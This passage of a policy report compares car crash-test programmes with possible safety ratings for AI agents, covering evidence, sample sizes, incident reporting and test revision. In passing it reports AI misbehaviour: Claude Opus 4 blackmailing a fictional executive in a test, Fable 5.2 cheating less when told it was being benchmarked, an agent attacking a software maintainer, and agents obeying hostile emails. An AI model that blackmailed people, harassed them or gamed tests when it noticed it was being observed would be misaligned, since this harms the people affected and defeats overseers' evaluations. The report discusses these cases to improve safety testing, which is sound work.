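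Results for pedestrians were mixed too. Bäumer and colleagues describe a European project that found no significant link between a car's pedestrian rating and the severity of pedestrians' injuries in British, German or French data, but the project could compare only one-star cars with two-star ones. A later German study of 7,576 accidents used points instead of stars, and estimated that a pedestrian hit by a car with 22 points was 35% less likely to die than one hit by a car with 5. The wider range of scores may explain the different result.

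### Other explanations for the link

Better-rated cars may also be heavier, newer or driven by more careful people, any of which could make the ratings look more predictive than they are. Researchers dealt with these confounders in different ways.

| Confounder | How it can mislead | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle weight | The heavier car usually comes off better in a collision | Kahane, Farmer and the small-overlap study adjusted for it; Lie and Tingvall corrected by 7% per 100 kg |
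| Driver's age and sex | Some drivers are more easily hurt in the same crash | Kahane, Farmer and the small-overlap study adjusted for both; Lie and Tingvall did not |
| Belt use | People in lower-rated vehicles wear belts less often | Kahane included only belted drivers; Schumacher and colleagues separated the two groups; Lie and Tingvall assumed that belt use differed little |
| Newer cars | Other safety equipment improves along with ratings | Lie and Tingvall compared rated cars with unrated ones from 1994 or later; Kullgren and colleagues allowed for the year of the crash; Schumacher and colleagues required certain airbags and stability control |
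| Driving habits | Some models attract people who crash more often or at higher speed | Kahane, Farmer, and Lie and Tingvall compared two drivers in the same crash; the small-overlap study counted deaths per crash, which leaves differences in speed |

Even if crash-test scores are linked to deaths after adjusting for other factors, that doesn't prove the test made cars safer. In Kahane's data, the share of cars with a poor composite score fell from 49% in the 1979–82 models to 9% in the 1987–91 models, and the risk of death in head-on crashes fell by 24%. But manufacturers were also under legal pressure to fit automatic belts and airbags during those years.

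A link between test scores and real-world harm may not last. Lie and Tingvall warned that a car designed entirely for good Euro NCAP results might not do well on the road, and recommended monitoring real crashes for signs of this.

### How little evidence agent tests have

No published study appears to have shown that AI agents with better safety scores cause less harm in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

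Most agent tests run in simulated workplaces. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 34 of 40 behavioural benchmarks use a sandbox, an environment closed off from real systems. Few benchmarks give more weight to severe failures, so most scores would be hard to relate to the amount of harm done.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines whether one agent-safety score can substitute for another when ranking models, and cites a study of 12 models that found low agreement among four benchmarks. This low agreement means that a single score can't represent an agent's safety in general. Each benchmark could still be valid, since each may predict a different kind of harm, as frontal and side crash tests do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* also checks scores against outside criteria, which it describes as stand-ins for real-world harm.

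Williams and colleagues came closest to the crash studies when they compared forecasts with behaviour after release. OpenAI's usual difficult prompts were barely better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes in behaviour. This is the most direct evidence on whether a conventional safety test predicts behaviour in use, and it is discouraging, though testers write such prompts to find failures, not to forecast how common they will be.

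That study and OpenAI's repeat of it using public conversations covered only one company's models, mostly in chats, and counted misbehaviour whether or not it harmed anyone. OpenAI's simulated coding sessions looked realistic to a judge model, but that doesn't show that an agent's safety score predicts incidents.

### What would count as evidence for agents

The basic measurement would be an incident rate, the number of harmful acts of a defined kind divided by the number of jobs in which they could have happened. For forged invoices, that means payments to criminals per million invoices handled. A rate across all jobs could mislead just as badly as the Corvette's death rate, because people may trust a well-rated agent with more dangerous work. In this invented example, the high-rated agent is twice as safe at both kinds of job:

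| Agent | Incidents per million payment jobs | Incidents per million writing jobs | Share of jobs that are payments | Incidents per million jobs overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rated | 10 | 1 | 80% | 8.2 |
| Low-rated | 20 | 2 | 20% | 5.6 |

The high-rated agent still has the higher overall rate, because it does far more payment jobs. Researchers should therefore compare agents on the same kind of job, with the same permissions.

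A company that already uses two agents could assign each job to one of them at random. Crash researchers can't assign drivers to cars, so agents are easier to study in this respect. Attacks may also provide a natural comparison when the same hostile email reaches hundreds of companies, since researchers can see which agents obeyed it, much as Kahane could see which driver survived.

Near misses happen more often than incidents, so they would provide results sooner. Examples include a payment to a criminal that a person refused to approve and a deleted file that the user restored in time. But Lie and Tingvall found a benefit for severe injuries that disappeared when they included minor ones, so researchers can't assume that near misses follow the same pattern as serious harm. A better monitor will also record more near misses, even if the agent is no more dangerous.

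Developers can collect both kinds of event by monitoring agents after release. They need to monitor each agent's actions as well as its results, because *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can score well on outcomes while taking dangerous steps that nobody detects. Testers should finalise the scores before seeing any incident data, so they can't choose the scoring method that best fits that data, as Kahane partly did with the 56 g boundary.

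### How many sessions a study would need

Suppose low-rated agents cause 10 incidents per million sessions and high-rated agents cause 5. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. The square of their sum is about 7.85, so *n* = 7.85 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005², or about 4.7 million sessions in each group. The expected number of incidents is about 47 among the low-rated agents and 24 among the high-rated ones.

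An agent that handles 100,000 sessions a day would reach that total in 47 days, whereas the small-overlap study needed crashes from nine years. But the requirement changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 million |
| Researchers count near misses, which are ten times as common in both groups | 470,000 |
| Monitors detect only half of the incidents in both groups | 9.4 million |
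| False alarms add 10 reports per million sessions to both groups | 11 million |
| Each attack succeeds in five sessions at once | 24 million |
| High-rated agents cause 8 incidents per million sessions, not 5 | 35 million |

The last row may be the most realistic, since a 20% reduction is close to what Kahane found for cars.

To show convincingly that a test predicts safety, a study needs several agents from different developers and enough sessions for each. Millions of sessions from only two agents could show which one was safer, but a test unrelated to safety would still have a 50% chance of giving that agent the better score. The chance of ranking the agents correctly by luck falls to one in six with three agents and one in 120 with five.

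### What reporting duties would have to collect

Developers hold most of this information, so a study across several companies would probably depend on a requirement to report it. If developers had to report only serious incidents, researchers would not know how many jobs ran without incident and could not calculate an incident rate. Kahane could use fatal crashes alone because each crash involved two cars to compare, but most agent incidents involve only one agent.

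| What to report | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Each incident, with its type and severity under a common definition | To count the same things at every company |
| Near misses, with the safeguard that stopped each one | To check whether they predict serious harm |
| The number of jobs of each type, including uneventful ones | To calculate rates |
| The agent's version, system prompt, tools and safeguards | To match each incident with the right test score |
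| The agent's permissions, and whether a person had to approve its actions | To separate the agent's behaviour from its surroundings, as crash studies do with belt use |
| Signs that several incidents came from one attack | To avoid treating them as independent |
| How the incident came to light | To see whether one company simply looks harder than another |

The study could miss a real difference between the groups if some developers detect a larger share of their incidents than others. If developers of low-rated agents noticed only half of their incidents, both groups in the example would report 5 per million sessions, and more data wouldn't reveal the difference. Inspecting random sessions would help with common failures, but these incidents are so rare that a sample of 100,000 sessions would contain only about one. An independent checker could insert simulated incidents into each company's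 monitoring system and measure the share that the system detects. Researchers could then use that share to correct the reported rates, as testers do for a grader that misses some failures.

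## Who runs the tests and when they are revised

As manufacturers improve their designs, more cars earn the top crash-test rating, until the test is saturated, meaning it no longer helps a buyer choose between them. Someone then has to notice this, design a harder test and pay for it. How soon that happens depends partly on who runs the programme.

### Three ways to pay for a crash test

Taxpayers fund NHTSA, which sets the legal standards and also runs the US government's five-star ratings. It can force a manufacturer to meet a standard, but not to do well in the ratings. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) describes the ratings as consumer information, "not a compliance program". Manufacturers can comment on proposed changes. They also declare which of their models pass the tests for driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking, and NHTSA puts a tick beside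 those models on its website.

Insurers and their trade associations pay for all of IIHS's work, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. IIHS's *Membership* counts more than 100 companies, which collect 94% of US premiums for private car liability insurance. IIHS has no legal powers. Its funders lose money when people are hurt, so they have little reason to want flattering ratings.

Insurers' interests aren't quite the same as a driver's, though. IIHS began rating head restraints in 1995 because neck sprains are the most common injury in US car insurance claims. It also tests automatic braking in reverse, because low-speed reversing crashes lead to many claims but seldom cause serious injury. It runs these tests only when it has time, since its main aim is to save lives.

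Euro NCAP is a consortium whose members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. Each member pays for at least one car's tests a year, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Manufacturers can also nominate their own cars, and whoever nominates a car normally pays for its tests.

That creates a conflict of interest, especially as the sponsor normally chooses the laboratory. Euro NCAP has the final say, and doesn't let a brand use the same laboratory more than three times in a row. If a car is still unrated six months after its first registrations, a member can take over and pay for the tests. If a manufacturer withholds required data, its car gets no points for that part of the assessment when a member is paying, and no rating at all when the manufacturer is paying. About 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, so these rules seem to secure cooperation without legal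 power.

| | NHTSA's ratings | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Insurers | Members and manufacturers, car by car |
| Legal power to demand a good score | None | None | None |
| What manufacturers do | Comment on changes; declare driver-assistance results | Supply film and data for some ratings | Sponsor tests; supply data and predictions |
| When the tests change | After public notice and comment, under a ten-year plan | At irregular intervals, when research finds a gap | Every three years |

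### How IIHS dealt with saturation

When IIHS introduced its moderate overlap test in 1995, 16% of the vehicles it rated earned a good rating. By 2013 all of them did, as Edwards and colleagues report. IIHS added the small overlap test in 2012 but didn't change the moderate overlap test until 2022, when it put a small female dummy in the back seat. It retired the original version in 2024.

For about nine years, the moderate overlap test couldn't distinguish between new cars, while protection in the back seat fell behind. *Revised Crash Test Highlights SUVs’ Lagging Rear Passenger Protection* reports that only two of 15 small SUVs (13%) earned a good rating in the updated test, close to the share in 1995. IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* reports that none of five small cars did, and that the rear dummy slid under the lap belt in all five. IIHS could probably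 have exposed this weakness sooner, since Euro NCAP began rating the back seat in 2015.

A saturated test still discourages manufacturers from removing the protection they added, and a legal standard can do the same. IIHS stopped rating roof strength in 2022, after the government phased in a similar standard between 2013 and 2017. ETSC, a European road safety campaign group, wants EU law to follow Euro NCAP in the same way. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) says that voluntary ratings don't replace legislation, and calls the 2026 protocols a blueprint for the next revision of the EU's vehicle safety rules.

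| IIHS test | Years in use | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Original moderate overlap | 1995–2024 | IIHS added a back-seat dummy in 2022 |
| Original side impact | 2003–2022 | In 2021 IIHS introduced a version with 82% more crash energy |
| Booster seats | 2008–2024 | IIHS stopped because most boosters earned the top rating |
| Roof strength | 2009–2022 | A similar federal standard was already in force |
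| Original automatic braking | 2013–2022 | In 2024 IIHS introduced a version with higher speeds, motorcycles and trucks |

IIHS made the side test harder because its research showed that people were still dying in side crashes more severe than the test, not just to spread out the scores. It is sensible to require similar evidence for any revision, because testers can always make a test hard enough to separate products, even if it no longer resembles anything that hurts people.

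### Fixed steps in Europe and delays in the United States

Euro NCAP announced in November 2022 that it would restructure its ratings in 2026 and then update them every three years. Ellway and colleagues date the next two updates to 2029 and 2032. Manufacturers therefore had more than three years' warning of the 2026 changes, which Euro NCAP (2025) describes as the largest since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. They had less warning of the details than of the general direction. Euro NCAP dated one version of its rules on choosing and testing cars November 2025, two months before the rules took effect.

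Testers make some revisions because conditions on the road have changed, rather than because scores are high. WardsAuto reports that Euro NCAP raised the weight of its moving barrier from 1,400 to 1,500 kg in 2026 because European cars had become heavier.

The US government's ratings have changed much more slowly. NHTSA set up the programme in 1978 and ran the first frontal tests in 1979, which probably explains why sources give different start dates. The last major upgrade applied to 2011 models. Federal law now requires a ten-year plan for the programme, with a new one at least every four years, according to PolicyRisk's *New Car Assessment Program Roadmap*.

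In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add tests of pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies, starting with 2026 models. The following April the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers and suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year. NHTSA agreed in September 2025 and moved the changes to 2027 models.

The Alliance had good reason to object that NHTSA hadn't published the final procedures for the pedestrian tests, since a manufacturer that redesigned a car or paid for testing might have had to start again. The Alliance also complained that only a limited number of models could pass at first. NHTSA replied that most cars don't need to pass a new rating test at the outset. That is surely right, since a test that nearly every car passes on its first day is already saturated.

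On 18 September 2026, NHTSA published its first pedestrian safety test results, in which 102 models from ten manufacturers met the criteria (*Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*). The 2027 ratings also cover the new driver-assistance technologies.

Further changes may take longer. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) summarises an August proposal to delay a rating for crash-avoidance technology by one year and the updated crash and overall ratings by two years. NHTSA would start assessing drowsy-driver detection systems with 2036 models, a decade after Euro NCAP put greater emphasis on driver monitoring. The public comment period closed on 16 October.

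The same proposal would drop two old tests, a rollover manoeuvre and a test of how side airbags affect people sitting too close to them. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* says that NHTSA believes both have achieved their goals. PolicyRisk gives a different reason for dropping the airbag test: its results were hard to reproduce and hadn't been shown to match real injuries. A test with those flaws should be dropped even if some cars still fail it.

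Michiel van Ratingen, who runs the rival programme Euro NCAP, told WardsAuto that NHTSA is slow because it is a regulator whose decisions have to pass through a divided Congress. The record only partly supports him. The 2025 delay followed a request from manufacturers and NHTSA's failure to finish its procedures, and Congress had tried to speed NHTSA up by requiring the ten-year plan. Staffing may explain some of the recent delays. NHTSA had 790 employees at its peak in 2024 and 554 by January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). But those staff losses can't explain why so little changed between 2011 and 2024.

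Legal standards can change even more slowly. Legis1 reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and that by 2022 the agency had completed six, all late. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to delay its automatic braking requirement from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A safety group called the delay unnecessary.

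### How notice helps and harms

Manufacturers need notice because a new test may require them to redesign a car, buy equipment and rebook their test tracks. If IIHS had announced the small overlap test and published final ratings the next day, buyers would have learned which cars were already strong, but manufacturers would have had no time to improve their cars. Notice also gives testers a chance to find their own mistakes. NHTSA planned to use the extra year to try its procedures on 2025 models and correct any errors or ambiguities.

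NHTSA's ticks for driver assistance suggest that manufacturers respond to a published target. About 6% of vehicles met its criteria for forward collision warning when it first recommended the technology in 2011, and 92% did by 2023. For automatic braking before a crash, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models. NHTSA treats these figures as evidence that its ticks work, but other pressures may have contributed. IIHS had been rating the same kind of system since 2013, and it credits a voluntary agreement it helped broker with making automatic braking standard.

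When testers announce the exact conditions of a test in advance, manufacturers can see where to economise, as Toyota did on the passenger's side of the RAV4. Testers can reduce this problem by announcing only the range of conditions.

Agent developers need much less notice than car manufacturers. They can retrain a model in weeks or months, so three years' warning would mostly give them time to tune it to the test. A month or two would usually be enough to check that their agent works with the test's tools and to dispute an unclear pass mark. Testers might allow longer for a new requirement that affects the whole product, such as adding a way for a person to approve every large payment.

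### Who could rate agents now

No organisation appears to publish safety ratings for AI agents like those for cars, though several have some of the expertise, money or legal power needed to do so.

NIST, the US standards agency, has an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its centre CAISI has already tested agents for hijacking. NIST can publish a standard but can't make a developer follow it, because it isn't a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute also tests leading models, and has relied on developers to give it access before release. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that it had tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which outsiders can't normally do without the developer's help.

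The Youth AI Safety Institute already publishes ratings, but for children's products rather than office agents. Hendrix reports that it has a $20 million annual budget and that its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation and philanthropies. Bruce Reed says the companies have no influence over the tests, the results or what the institute publishes. He would welcome a government programme but thinks this work is hard for a government to do.

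By May 2026, according to Hendrix, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 a high risk and Anthropic's Claude a moderate one. In October, the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for teenagers. The OpenAI Foundation supports the institute, so this rating is some evidence of independence. Claude's better rating may be accurate, but because Anthropic is also a funder, readers have to wonder whether it is, and they can't easily tell.

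In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI. Such a body would have only the powers that governments or companies agreed to give it.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, using standardised protocols, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Act doesn't specify a set of agent scenarios, so the Commission or a standards body would still have to choose one.

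US states mostly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the laws in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the one in Illinois.

| Body or law | What it can compel |
|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Nothing; companies choose whether to follow NIST's standards |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early access depends on agreement with developers |
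| Youth AI Safety Institute | Nothing; it relies on publicity |
| Hassabis's proposed body | Nothing as a proposal |
| European Union | Adversarial testing and incident reports; the Commission can also evaluate a model and restrict its sale |
| California, since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
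| Illinois, from 2027 | Independent audits of large developers every year, starting in 2028 |

An audit or a published framework can show whether a developer has kept its own promises, but not which of two agents is safer, unless both developers made the same promises and tested them the same way. Requirements to publish a framework or be audited are therefore closer to the legal minimum for cars than to a safety rating, and they lack the common crash test that the minimum for cars usually includes.

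A rating programme could test released agents without legal powers, by using an ordinary customer account. It would need companies to cooperate, voluntarily or by law, to test an agent before release or to get the counts of incidents and jobs that researchers need to check whether the scores predict harm. The best arrangement may be for an independent body to run the ratings and for governments to collect the incident reports and share them with it.

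Insurers that cover businesses against fraud and data breaches could fund such a body, since they would gain from safer agents as car insurers gain from safer cars. But they would have less reason to test for harms they don't cover. An insurer might care a great deal about a forged invoice and very little about an agent that publishes a personal attack on someone without a policy.

### A benchmark that lasted eight months

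Crash-test programmes can wait a few years between revisions because a new car takes years to design. AI models change much faster, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments, so it measures ability rather than safety. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. That November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

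That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on which set-up counts, and a programme has to settle that in its protocol before any model reaches the top score. Even so, reaching 70% took only eight months, whereas manufacturers took 18 years to go from 16% to 100% in the moderate overlap test.

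Safety scenarios can saturate quickly too. Claude Opus 4 nearly always blackmailed the fictional executive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025 after training it on similar scenarios, almost never did.

If a suite saturated after eight months and its testers revised it every three years, it would be of little use for comparing agents for 28 of those 36 months. If they checked it every three months and took two months to prepare a replacement, that period would last at most about five months.

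### Four triggers for revision

An agent programme could check its test suite every three months against a short list of triggers for revision, set in advance in the protocol. The thresholds below are suggestions, and testers should adjust them after about a year of results.

| Trigger | Threshold | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Three-quarters of the agents rated in the past six months earn the top grade | Look for harms that the suite misses, then add harder scenarios |
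| Gap between public and hidden scores | An agent's gap exceeds the reference agent's by at least 6 percentage points | Confirm the gap with new runs, then replace the public scenarios |
| New kind of incident | One confirmed severe case that no scenario covers | Write a scenario within 30 days and run it unscored at first |
| Major model change | A new ability that the suite doesn't test, or a new sensitivity to being tested | Rerun the suite at once and revise the affected scenarios |

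When a scenario looks saturated, agent testers can run it many more times, an option that crash laboratories lack. Testers need about 200 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of telling one that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 20%. If the rates are 1% and 2%, they need about 2,300 runs of each. The safer agent fails half as often in both cases, so a scenario that looks saturated after 200 runs may still show a useful difference after more. But at some point the extra runs cost more than a new scenario would.

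Testers also shouldn't drop a scenario about a severe act just because every agent passes it, since every agent is supposed to. They can stop using it to compare agents and keep it as a minimum requirement, much as a legal standard replaced the roof-strength test.

Testers need to compare an agent's gap between public and hidden scores with the reference agent's, because the hidden scenarios may be harder. Suppose the reference agent fails 10% of public runs and 14% of hidden ones, and a new agent fails 5% and 15%. Their gaps are 4 and 10 points, so the new agent's is 6 points larger. If each of the four figures comes from 500 runs, the margin of error on that difference is a little over 5 points, so chance alone would often push the difference past a smaller threshold.

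A single incident shows that a failure can happen, though it is weak evidence of how often. After an OpenClaw agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer, testers could have written a scenario about a rejected code change within days. They should run such a scenario unscored for one round, so that they can fix its faults and developers aren't penalised for a requirement they couldn't have foreseen. The new state laws could make incidents a more useful trigger for new scenarios, provided that governments pass on enough detail for testers to reconstruct what happened.

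Every new model version needs a retest, but the scenarios need revising only if the new version makes them unreliable. Fable 5.2 may be an example. In one coding environment, it cheated far less when told that the task was a benchmark, whereas Fable 5.1 did not. If the result holds up elsewhere, scenarios that worked for Fable 5.1 would need to look much more like ordinary work for Fable 5.2.

Frequent revision may make it hard for buyers to compare an agent rated in March with one rated in September, so every score should state the version of the suite used, and testers should run the old and new versions side by side for one round. IIHS did this with the moderate overlap test from 2022 to 2024. Small developers may also struggle to keep paying for new tests, and a programme that charges for each test would earn more by revising too often. Setting thresholds for revision in advance would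 limit this incentive and make it harder for a developer to delay a revision it expects to do badly on.

Developers should still be able to comment on a proposed change, within a fixed period. When NHTSA proposed to rate automatic braking in reverse in May 2026, it allowed about 60 days for comments, then added another 30 at the Alliance's request (NHTSA, 2026). Ninety days makes little difference to a car that took years to design, but it is more than a third of the time that scores on ARC-AGI-3 took to rise from under 1% to 100%. For an agent suite, 30 days without an extension would be more reasonable, and testers could use the next quarterly review to correct any mistakes that developers found after the comment period.
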